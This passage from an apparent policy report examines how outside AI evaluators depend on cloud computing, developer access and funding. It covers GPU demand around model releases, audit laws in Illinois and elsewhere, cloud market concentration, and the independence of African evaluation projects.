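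With three weeks or less to test a model, evaluators mostly rely on tests and software they already have. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators usually lack time to design new methods, build an agent's supporting software or rerun failed tests. Evaluators can do much of the preparation in quieter months on models that are already public, so they still use computing between releases.

Suppose an evaluator needs 10,000 GPU-hours in each of eight quiet months, 30,000 in each of three months with an ordinary release, and 60,000 in one month with a major release. Its total for the year is 230,000 GPU-hours, an average of about 19,167 a month. If it had exactly that average available every month and couldn't carry any over, it would leave about 73,000 GPU-hours unused in the quiet months and fall short by the same amount, nearly a third of its annual need, in the other four.

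Monthly totals understate peak demand. Spread evenly over a month, 60,000 GPU-hours would take about 82 GPUs running day and night. If the developer allows only one week, the same work takes about 357. An evaluator testing a closed model through an API would have the same problem with limits on tokens per minute. Evaluators testing the same model before release are likely to reach their peaks at the same time.

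A longer evaluation window reduces the number of GPUs needed at once, but it may increase total GPU time, because evaluators can use the extra days to repeat tests and try better methods. Developers have to supervise the work for longer and may have to delay the release. If the model changes a lot during those weeks, the evaluator will have tested a different version from the one the developer releases, and may need to repeat some tests.

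### Audit laws and their dates

Charnock and colleagues describe many outside assessments as voluntary. Several American states have now passed laws on outside audits or verification, but only Illinois requires developers to have them. The table, which draws on Kalkar and colleagues, gives each measure's status in October 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it does | Must developers get an audit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
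| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Yes |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State designation for verification organisations, which they need by 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | State registry that AI auditors must join by 2029 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Pilot with up to five approved verification organisations | No |
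| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Assessments every six months for very large frontier developers | Only if it passes |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year by licensed organisations | Not in force |

Virginia has also commissioned a study of verification organisations, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set safety rules for large developers, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither requires annual outside audits.

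The Illinois law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have the audit, and up to $3 million for each later one.

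This will create work for auditors but perhaps little demand for GPUs. The auditor has to check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, and can do so largely by reading documents and interviewing staff. The law doesn't require the auditor to test models. Developers must publish how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. This puts some pressure on them to involve someone, but a developer could presumably report that nobody was involved. An auditor might choose to rerun some of a developer's tests to check the published results, and would then need model access and computing.

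The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signing of the law, also covers models that developers use only internally. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. This could lead developers to run more tests between public releases, although the text doesn't require outside evaluators to run them.

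A federal law could replace some state requirements instead of adding to them. Illinois can let a developer comply through a federal law that requires substantially equivalent audits, and the federal discussion draft would override some state AI laws. If Congress passed the FRONTIER AI Act, a developer might therefore have two assessments a year and no separate Illinois audit.

The voluntary schemes could still create some demand for evaluation. Under Connecticut's pilot, a company whose system passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case, which gives companies at risk of being sued a reason to pay for verification. California's two laws mainly affect who can offer these services. Auditors will have to spend time and money on registering, and some may register before they have any customers.

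Legal deadlines are easier to plan for than releases because evaluators know them years ahead, but they can also make many developers need the same people at once. In Illinois, the audit duty will begin on the same day in 2028 for every developer that already meets the thresholds, and the auditors must have experience working with specialists in the safety of these models.

### From occasional audits to continuous checks

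How thorough an audit is also affects when it uses computing. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give:

- AAL-1 takes from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor tests one system, mostly by sending it requests through an API. They estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.
- AAL-2 takes at least several months and covers the company's practices as well as its systems. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and does some continuous monitoring, for about $1 million or more.
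- AAL-3 involves the lead auditor for several years. Automated software monitors the models' behaviour, where the developer uses them, and how much computing it uses.
- AAL-4 would involve continuous verification strong enough to catch a developer that was deliberately deceiving its auditors. Several teams would check the work independently, without relying on any of the same resources.

The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could each cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues call all these estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable, AAL-2 could be achievable by mid-2026, AAL-3 was at least very difficult, and AAL-4 was infeasible. Most outside testing will therefore probably remain occasional for some time.

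One recommendation is to check each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would review governance, security and other slow-changing areas once or twice a year. A release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously check anything that can change from day to day, such as the model's settings and its behaviour through the API. If the software found an important change, the auditor's earlier conclusion would not stand until someone had reviewed the change.

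Continuous checks create steady demand, but they reduce the peaks only if they replace some of the testing before a release. An evaluator can do some of that testing earlier, on checkpoints, while the developer is still training the model. It can then use the time just before release for its most important tests and for any whose results seem likely to have changed. This requires access well before the release. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators, which could give them that access. Early testing would reduce the peak only slightly if the model changed so much late in training that the evaluator had to repeat its tests.

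### How the invented year could change

All the figures in this table are invented. They start from the year of 230,000 GPU-hours and make one change at a time.

| Change | Total GPU-hours | Monthly average | Busiest month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 230,000 | 19,167 | 60,000 |
| Half the extra release testing moves to continuous checks | 230,000 | 19,167 | 39,583 |
| Continuous checks add 5,000 a month and replace nothing | 290,000 | 24,167 | 65,000 |
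| The developer cancels the major release | 180,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| The major release slips into the month of another release | 230,000 | 19,167 | 80,000 |
| A law adds two assessments of 15,000, one in the busiest month | 260,000 | 21,667 | 75,000 |
| Release tests need twice as much extra computing | 340,000 | 28,333 | 110,000 |

Moving half of the extra release testing into continuous checks cuts demand in the busiest month by about a third and raises it in each quiet month to about 14,600 GPU-hours. If the checks are added without reducing release testing, demand rises in every month, including the busiest.

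A pause by a developer can lower or raise demand for evaluation. If the developer cancels its major release, the evaluator needs 50,000 fewer GPU-hours that year. If the developer only postpones the release, the evaluator still has to do the work, and may have to do it alongside tests of another model. A pause in training would take longer to reduce demand, because models the developer has already trained may still need testing. Demand could rise during a pause if the developer stopped because of a safety problem and wanted outside tests before it resumed.

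A new law's effect on demand for computing depends on whether it requires anyone to test a model. An Illinois audit based on documents and interviews might require no GPU-hours. The federal assessments might require many, especially for an evaluator with several clients. If three developers had the same deadline and each assessment took 15,000 GPU-hours, the evaluator would need 45,000 GPU-hours in about a month.

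Longer tasks increase both total and peak demand, because evaluators use their hardest tests on new models while many routine tests stay the same. At $2.50 a GPU-hour, the price Hugging Face used for an H100, the original year costs $575,000. If the extra computing for release tests doubled and the hourly price fell by 30%, the year would still cost slightly more, at $595,000.

Longer tasks also take up more of the test window, and extra GPUs may not shorten them. Suppose a rollout takes two days and the developer allows a week for testing. The evaluator can run hundreds of rollouts in parallel, but if it discovers a fault at the end of the first run, it has time for only two more.

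## How a few suppliers can restrict an evaluator

A market is concentrated when a few sellers make most of the sales. Buyers then have fewer alternatives if a seller raises its price, limits its service or refuses to serve them. Concentration needs to be measured separately for cloud computing and closed models, because an evaluator can rent a server from dozens of companies but may have only one source for the model it wants to test.

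### How concentrated each market is

Customers worldwide spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) gives Amazon 26% of that, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a total of 61%. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports that Amazon lost three points over the year, Microsoft lost one and Google gained three, which implies that the three companies had about 62% a year earlier. The next largest suppliers, Oracle and Alibaba, have 4% each.

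Economists often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of 100 equal sellers scores 100. The worldwide cloud market scores about 1,400. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, American regulators call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Britain's cloud market is above that threshold. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the £10.5 billion British customers spent on cloud services in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe as CMA concludes UK cloud market* (2025). TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft* puts Google's share at 5 to 10%. Even at the bottom of those ranges, the three companies alone bring the index to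 1,825. An evaluator that must keep its data in one country may therefore have less choice than the worldwide figures suggest.

These figures cover all cloud services, and AI accounts for only about a third of the worldwide market. An evaluator renting GPUs can also use smaller GPU clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which mainly rent out AI processors. These smaller clouds had 5% of the whole market in early 2026 and a "substantially larger share" of its AI segments, Synergy's chief analyst John Dinsdale said in Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026).

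To measure access to a closed model, it makes more sense to count the companies that can independently grant it than to use market shares. OpenAI's share of all AI sales is irrelevant to whether an evaluator can test GPT-5.6 Sol. For an unreleased model, normally only the developer can grant access, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 10,000, its maximum.

### Cloud suppliers with a stake in the results

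Google develops the Gemini models and runs Google Cloud. Cloud suppliers also have partnerships with other developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By November 2024, Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic. In October 2025, after OpenAI reorganised, Microsoft announced that it held about 27% of the company. Both developers have raised more money since, so the stakes will have changed.

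Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, reported on these three partnerships in January 2025. The cloud suppliers had received equity, a share of revenue, and some consultation and exclusivity rights. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. FTC staff warned that the partnerships could harm competition by affecting other companies' access to computing and engineers, making it harder for the developers to change supplier, and giving the suppliers sensitive technical and business information. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, and they did not examine safety testing.

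Some AI developers now rent out computing. SpaceX, which owns the developer formerly called xAI, launched cloud services in 2026 and already has about 3% of the market, according to TelecomTV. An evaluator that tested SpaceX's Grok models on SpaceX's servers would depend on the same company for both.

### Prices and shortages

In July 2026, Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported testers' complaints that larger tests of models' security skills were using so much computing that some had become too expensive to build. These high costs don't prove that cloud suppliers are overcharging, because agents' tasks have become longer and some of the expense isn't for computing. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that one harder cybersecurity test would require him to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

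Price competition seems to work better for GPUs than for closed models. Smaller GPU clouds charge much less than companies like Amazon, according to *AWSの支配が揺らぎ、“新興勢”が躍進* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT. An evaluator running an open-weight model can use these cheaper clouds. If OpenAI raises the price of a model that only it sells, evaluators of that model have to pay more, do fewer runs or ask for credits, which can also create bias.

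In a shortage, suppliers have to choose whom to serve. The best available sign of pressure on the large clouds is their backlog, the value of orders they have received but not yet fulfilled. Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025* puts Amazon's backlog at $200 billion in September 2025, and Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 29% in Q4 2025* (2026) puts it at $244 billion three months later. Google's backlog rose from $108.2 billion to $157.7 billion in one quarter of 2025.

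A backlog includes contracts for computing that customers don't want until later years, so it is only a rough guide and doesn't show how long an evaluator would wait for a few hundred GPUs. In February 2026, @IT reported that many companies struggled to get enough GPUs, and cited a McKinsey analysis in which tight supply was a bottleneck for the whole market. Cloud spending has grown faster in every quarter since then, which fits continued heavy demand but also means that suppliers have been adding capacity.

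When computing capacity is short, a supplier has good commercial reasons to serve its large customers first, and some of those are developers in which it has invested. An evaluator using on-demand capacity has no claim on any particular machine. One option is to reserve capacity, if the evaluator can commit to it before the shortage.

Developers also ration access to their models, and this is the clearest documented case of a supplier's limit reducing outside testing. Researchers told Axios that they often get a single endpoint, the address where their software sends requests to the model. They share the endpoint and its rate limit with other testers, so they reach the limit quickly and can't run large tests before the model's release.

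### Losing access, and keeping it on conditions

Heim and colleagues propose that governments enforce AI rules by having cloud suppliers refuse computing to developers that break them. A supplier could also cut off a customer for its own reasons. In January 2021, Amazon suspended the social network Parler with about a day's notice, saying that Parler had failed to deal with violent posts. Parler took about five weeks to come back online. An evaluator would probably find a new host sooner, because Parler was unusually unpopular and other suppliers had dropped it too. But if an evaluator had only two weeks to test a model, a much shorter interruption could still make it lose the whole test.

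Developers have also withdrawn access to their models. Wired reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. Anthropic said OpenAI had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, but that it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The case shows that a developer can end ordinary access on its own judgement and decide whether to make an exception for safety work. OpenAI is a competitor rather than an outside evaluator, so the case is not evidence of a developer punishing criticism.

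A supplier can restrict an evaluator by setting conditions on access, even without cutting it off. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required that they review and approve the report before publication. An evaluator in that position can run every test it wants and still be unable to publish a result. Developers have a legitimate reason to check for trade secrets or dangerous details, but the right to approve a whole report goes beyond that.

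Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He attributes short test windows, limited API access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. It can matter even if a developer never threatens an evaluator, because the evaluator knows it will need permission again for the next model.

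### Who can see a confidential test

Evaluators keep some questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons may also contain dangerous information. But to test a closed model, evaluators have to send their questions to computers that the developer controls.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, treat this as half of a wider conflict. Let P be the information that a party wants to keep private and R the information that it requires from the other party, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

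P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

In the first overlap, the evaluator needs something the developer wants to keep private, such as a version of the model without safeguards. In the second, the developer needs access to the evaluator's private information. For example, a developer that checks requests for misuse may need to read prompts the evaluator wants to keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues find that current ways of giving outsiders access mostly protect the developer and rarely account for the evaluator's privacy.

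ARC-AGI's creators tested OpenAI's o3 model on only a "semi-private" set of problems from their reasoning test and held back the fully private set. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this choice to the difficulty of keeping questions from a developer that runs the API. The case is evidence that the risk of exposure can limit which questions an evaluator uses, not that OpenAI misused the questions.

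A cloud supplier normally learns much less. It has billing information and basic technical data about how a customer uses its hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell training from ordinary use of a model and to estimate how much computing the customer used. They say a supplier would need direct access to the customer's code and data to confirm whether the customer ran a particular evaluation.

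Evaluators still have some reason for caution, because their questions and logs are on the supplier's machines and they rely on its promises and security to keep them private. Heim and colleagues see promise in confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a program is using it. With further development, it might let customers prove what they ran without revealing the details. Renting a separate server does not keep an evaluator's prompts to a closed model private, since they still go to the developer.

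### The cost of moving to another cloud

Fewer than 1% of British cloud customers change supplier in a year, according to TechRadar's report on findings by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). One reason is egress fees, which suppliers charge for moving data out of their clouds. The CMA found that these fees most affect smaller customers and those with large amounts of stored data, according to TechFinitive's *UK regulator says Microsoft and AWS monopoly damages cloud competition*.

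For many evaluators, however, egress fees should be small. The invented 30-step agent from the cost example processed about 945,000 tokens in each rollout. At roughly four bytes a token, its log would be less than 4 megabytes even if the harness saved the whole conversation at every step, and 6,000 such logs would total about 23 gigabytes. At an invented fee of 9 cents a gigabyte, moving those logs would cost about $2, and moving five terabytes of virtual machines and open-weight models would cost $450.

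Rebuilding the software costs far more. Clouds have different features and interfaces, and the hosting company OVHcloud told the CMA that such technical barriers are the most important obstacle to switching. Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, adds the expense of retraining staff who know only one supplier's system. METR's platform has roughly 460 separate items on Amazon's cloud. To move it, an engineer would have to find an equivalent for many of them, test that the sandboxes still isolate the agent, and check that the move has not changed the results.

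Amazon, Microsoft and Google already offer free data transfers to departing customers. Google gives its customers 60 days to finish, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. These offers may not cover an evaluator that stays with one supplier and keeps a working backup at another, because it isn't leaving.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers a right to switch cloud suppliers. Under the text adopted in 2023, a supplier may require no more than two months' notice and normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge for switching. Amazon and Microsoft have also agreed to extend the Act's standards to British customers, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions Around Use* (2026). These rules help an evaluator plan a move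 for a quiet part of the year, but they would not help if it lost its cloud account in the middle of a two-week test.

### What competition authorities have done

British regulators have been examining the cloud market since at least 2023, when the communications regulator Ofcom recommended a full inquiry. In *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the inquiry group of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that competition was not working well. The group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them.

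The CMA's board accepted voluntary steps by both companies in March 2026 to reduce egress fees and make their clouds work better with others. In *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition*, the CMA says it can use voluntary steps to get results quickly and return to formal powers if necessary. It found in an October update on its *Business software and cloud services* page (2026) that the companies could do more to improve customers' choice.

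The following month, the CMA asked cloud developers for evidence about identity and access management software, which controls who can use which part of a system, and Kubernetes, which runs and manages programs across many machines. Both affect how easily developers can use several clouds. They also matter to evaluators because AISI's sandboxing tools can run on Kubernetes, and an evaluator must rebuild its access controls carefully when it moves to another cloud, especially if it holds keys to unreleased models.

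The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft charges more for its software on Amazon's and Google's clouds than on its own. An evaluator that builds a simulated office network with Windows servers, to test whether an agent can break into it, could therefore pay more if it uses Amazon's or Google's cloud. In October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for its business software. The deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027 (*Proposed decision*, 2026).

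In November 2025 the European Commission opened three cloud investigations, two of them into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. In June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that they should, even though neither service meets the law's usual numerical thresholds. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites customers' difficulty in leaving and says that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when customers choose a cloud.

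Both companies object. Amazon says that competition in Europe is healthy, while Microsoft says that regulators are ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. Synergy's figures partly support Microsoft's point, since Google gained three points of market share in a year. At the end of November 2026, two people with direct knowledge of the matter expected the Commission to confirm the designations within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. The companies would then have six months to comply. In the third investigation, the Commission is examining whether the Act's existing rules suit cloud services, and it aims to finish within 18 months.

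Gatekeepers must let customers move their data and use other companies' services alongside the gatekeepers' own, and they face limits on favouring their own products. These measures could all help evaluators, but none would require a developer to let an evaluator test an unreleased model or to raise the evaluator's rate limit.

### Does cloud concentration threaten evaluation?

The argument that it does has five premises:

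1. Evaluators cannot do their work without rented computing.
2. A few companies supply most of that computing.
3. Those companies have a financial interest in the developers whose models evaluators test.
4. An evaluator that loses its supplier cannot replace it in time.
5. A supplier would use this position against an evaluator whose results threatened its investment.

Evaluators rely heavily on rented computing. Those testing closed models could own some of the ordinary processors their sandboxes need, but an evaluator that hosts a large open-weight model has a harder time doing without a cloud supplier.

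Three companies dominate the market, and all three have interests in leading developers. But other suppliers' 39% share still came to about $65 billion in one quarter. Synergy counted nine smaller GPU clouds among the 40 largest suppliers in the second quarter of 2026, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). An evaluator that moves to one of them takes on a different risk. Dinsdale expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

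Evaluators need very little of this capacity. The hypothetical year of 230,000 GPU-hours cost $575,000, about a millionth of the $558 billion that customers worldwide spent on cloud services in the year to September 2026. Its heaviest week needed only about 357 GPUs, while the data centres used for advanced AI hold tens of thousands of processors. A modest supplier could therefore serve the evaluator. But an evaluator this small has no bargaining power, because losing its business would barely affect a large cloud provider.

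Whether an evaluator can replace its supplier in time depends largely on how it has prepared. If it has used only one cloud, it may have to rebuild its system and wait for a higher quota. If it already has a tested installation and an adequate quota elsewhere, it could move some of its work within a test window.

The least certain claim is that a supplier would act against an evaluator. A financial stake gives a supplier a motive, but doesn't show that it would act on it. The supplier would first need to know what the evaluator was testing, which is hard to tell from hardware use alone, although some evaluators publish both their clients and their cloud supplier. It would also risk drawing attention from regulators already investigating the market. A shortage seems a more likely danger than retaliation, because a supplier that serves its biggest customers first can delay an evaluator without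 meaning to.

Cloud concentration is therefore a manageable risk, and it is greatest for evaluators who host large open-weight models. For closed models, testers' complaints to Axios suggest that the restrictions come mainly from the developers, who set the rate limits and release dates.

### Why more clouds do not raise a developer's limit

Suppose an evaluator wants to test three versions of an unreleased model, each with different safeguards, by running 200 tasks ten times on each version. That makes 6,000 rollouts. At 945,000 tokens per rollout, the total is 5.67 billion tokens. Suppose also that the developer's endpoint is limited to a million tokens a minute, counting both input and output. All these figures are invented.

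| Arrangement | Shortest time to finish |
| --- | --- |
| The evaluator has the endpoint to itself | 3.9 days |
| Four evaluators share it equally | 15.8 days |
| Four share it, and the evaluator rents twice as many sandboxes | 15.8 days |
| Four share it, and the developer doubles the cap | 7.9 days |

The test can go no faster than its slowest part. If the sandboxes could finish in two days, doubling them would reduce that to one day, but the agents would spend most of their time waiting for the model to reply. A new cloud supplier with cheaper and more plentiful machines would not speed up the test. Outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days, and the four sharing the endpoint could not finish in that time unless they cut their tests or persuaded the developer to change the limit.

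Competition between developers does not help either, because an evaluator cannot assess OpenAI's model by testing Anthropic's. For a released model, a second cloud licensed to offer it may provide a separate allowance. Before release, the developer would have to put the model on that cloud and give the evaluator access.

With an open-weight model, the evaluator could rent more GPUs and run more copies, and the time to finish would fall roughly in proportion, so competition between cloud providers would directly affect how much testing it could afford. With a closed model, the evaluator has to negotiate with the developer for a higher limit, a dedicated endpoint or an earlier start.

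## When borrowed resources compromise independence

An evaluator is independent if it can choose its own tests, run and repeat them, interpret the results, publish what it finds, and keep working after an unwelcome finding. It may have only some of these freedoms. For example, it might be able to design any test it likes but need the developer's approval to publish, or be free to publish but lack the money to run a test again.

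*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines independence in much the same way. Evaluators must be able to judge and report without undue influence from the developer or their computing provider, and must have the means to repeat their tests and continue their work over the years.

Independence is different from impartiality, which means not leaning towards a particular result. An impartial evaluator is still dependent if a developer can stop its work. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, says on its *Funders* page that it invests part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks. The shares might give it a reason to hope that AI companies do well, but they don't give anyone the power to block its reports.

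An evaluator can rely on outside funding and still be independent. METR, for example, could not pay its staff without donations. Its independence depends on whether a donor can take the money back, or attach conditions to it, because of an evaluation's result.

### Who designs the test and who controls the machines

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of power. Design authority is control over what evaluators test, how they score it and how they interpret the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the compute, data, funding and model access that an evaluation depends on.

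Design authority can also be weaker or stronger. An organisation with only "content authority" contributes tasks, translations or data within rules that someone else has set. One with "framework authority" sets those rules itself, including what counts as harm and how to score the answers.

Adan and colleagues say that an evaluator holds infrastructure authority if it controls its resources for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at will. They therefore treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own and free credits from a supplier as only partly so. Combining the two kinds of power gives four configurations:

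| Configuration | Who has design authority | Who has infrastructure authority | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or shared | Others | Kenya's AI Safety Institute in joint government tests |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody because no models ran | AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office in a 2025 joint test |
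| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, wholly or partly | Lelapa AI in South Africa |

These groups need different kinds of help. An evaluator that designs its own tests but runs them on expiring credits mainly needs resources that last. Giving more GPUs to an institute that only translates someone else's questions would not let it decide what to test.

### Twelve African projects

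Adan and colleagues looked for evaluations of AI in African languages and settings between November 2022 and December 2025. From more than 200 candidate sources, they selected 12 projects with enough public documentation to analyse, so the sample is not representative. Two projects reviewed other people's evaluations without running any models, and in another two no African author helped with design or analysis. In the remaining eight, they could rate how independently an African evaluator ran or took part in tests.

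Only two projects got the top rating. One was by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation. The other was SAfriSenti, in which South African universities collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages and tested how well models recognised their sentiment. Four projects were partly independent, including Lelapa's, which ran on eight GPUs paid for with free Microsoft credits. The remaining two were joint government tests, in which Kenya's institute had minimal independence or none.

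Sunbird used a grant from the Hewlett Foundation to study how much recorded speech a model needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. The study took about 20 hours of high-end GPU time in total, which would cost about $50 at the $2.50 an hour used in earlier examples. The foundation had no say in the design, and no computing supplier could restrict publication.

IrokoBench translated three language-model tests into 17 African languages. Its team, too, designed the work and published it independently, but it relied on five short-term sources for resources: the Lacuna Fund, Oracle's computing credits, OpenAI's researcher programme, an academic programme for Google's Gemma models and a grant from Cohere For AI. The team had to apply to each separately. To test next year's models, it may have to apply to all five again, and OpenAI and Google would decide whether to support tests of the kind of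 product they sell.

Sunbird also has to find more money when its grant ends. Its job was easier, though, because it trained and tested its own speech models. An evaluator testing OpenAI's closed models needs OpenAI's service no matter who pays for the tokens, so a grant like Sunbird's would have solved only part of IrokoBench's problem.

Computing was not the main obstacle in every project. Researchers in Barcelona used a single consumer-grade graphics card to test an ultrasound model on scans from hospitals in five African countries. Their paper credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images but documents no African role in designing the test or analysing the results, and a donated GPU would not have changed that.

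Adan and colleagues acknowledge that infrastructure authority and independence are linked partly by definition, because they count being able to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They argue that the cases are still informative, since no project with design authority alone got above partial independence. But those projects already fit their definition of partial independence, which is controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that can be withdrawn. Their study is better evidence of how common such dependence is, because the African evaluator did not fully control the infrastructure in six of the eight rated projects.

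Under their published terms, none of the programmes that supplied these projects offers long-term access that renews automatically. Google's cloud research credits, for example, expire at the end of each cycle, and researchers must then compete for them again. None of the commercial programmes publishes its rules on what researchers may publish, so applicants can't check in advance whether the supplier will want a say.

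### Three joint government tests

To find out whether poverty explained the pattern, Adan and colleagues examined a group of mostly rich countries, the international network of government institutes. The network has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of agents in July 2025. Ten institutes took part in each of the first two tests and nine in the third, which gives 29 records of what an institute did.

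In eight of the records, an institute led a test or part of one, and in all eight it also ran models. In another fourteen, an institute had a smaller role, and it ran models in only five. The remaining seven records come from the pilot, whose report names only the three leaders.

Kenya's role in design grew between the tests, but it gained no more control over infrastructure. In February 2025 its institute marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In July it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, supplied the marking guides and led the analysis. France, South Korea and Australia also contributed substantially to the design without leading, but they ran models themselves.

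Canada has no recorded model runs either, so a country's income does not fully explain who gets to run them. Canada or Kenya may have chosen to specialise in other work. The reports might also have left out some of the smaller participants' work.

In the July test, automated judges disagreed with human reviewers 15 to 41% of the time, depending on the judge model. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the judges, and no Indian institute took part. The division of work may not have caused the errors, but a Kenyan institute running its own tests could have tried a different judge.

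### Enough compute, time and autonomy

AEF-1 is a standard for outside evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. By Adan and colleagues' account, it has three minimum conditions that bear on borrowed resources:

- The evaluator has enough compute for iterative and exploratory testing. A budget for one planned run would not meet this, because evaluators often learn from a first attempt what they should have tested.
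- It has enough time for a thorough assessment.
- It decides the scope and methods of the evaluation and how to present the results.

The standard also calls for technical access, meaning at least the ability to send the model open-ended queries and ideally access to its internals. None of the eight projects with an African evaluator documents that it met every condition. Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. Sunbird and SAfriSenti came closest, and were limited by funding rather than by a supplier's rules.

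AEF-1 applies to a particular evaluation, so meeting its conditions once does not ensure that an evaluator can continue. A team with generous credits for three months could satisfy it in March and have no credits left to test the developer's next model in June. The developer could also meet the conditions for a friendly evaluator and decline to work with a critical one.

### Why credits can make criticism expensive

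An evaluator may rely on free computing credits from the developer whose model it tests. The developer would prefer a good result and can withdraw the credits, so the evaluator might lose them if its report is unfavourable. This gives it a reason to soften its wording or avoid tests that could embarrass the developer. Credits from a cloud supplier that has invested in the developer could have the same effect.

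Adan and colleagues cite a 2021 essay by Meredith Whittaker, who argues that researchers dependent on the industry's infrastructure face pressure even without explicit censorship. An evaluator only has to think that criticism might be costly:

expected cost of an unwelcome finding = increase in the chance of losing the credits × cost of replacing them

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator gets credits worth $400,000 a year from a developer and thinks a harsh report would raise its chance of losing them by 10 percentage points, so the report has an expected cost of $40,000. If the evaluator could replace three quarters of the credits from another source, losing them would cost it $100,000 and the expected cost would fall to $10,000. If the developer could not withdraw the credits, the expected cost would be zero until the credits came up for renewal.

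Disclosing the credits does not directly change either term. Readers can take the credits into account, and a developer may be less likely to end them after a critical report because doing so would look bad. But a reader who learns that an evaluator took $400,000 in credits still can't tell whether it left anything out of its report. Disclosure is easy and worth doing, but it does little to help an evaluator worried about next year's budget.

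Having several suppliers makes losing one less damaging if they sell interchangeable things. Credits from Google can replace credits from Amazon for running sandboxes or an open-weight model, but they can't pay for a test of OpenAI's latest closed model. More suppliers can also mean more deadlines and more chances for something to go wrong, as IrokoBench's five applications show.

Irrevocable grants are better because the evaluator keeps the money whatever it finds. The grant should last long enough to cover the report and some work afterwards. If the funder cared about the result, a one-year grant that came up for renewal a month after publication would still leave the evaluator under much of the same pressure. Sunbird's funder had no obvious stake in how much speech data a Kinyarwanda model needs.

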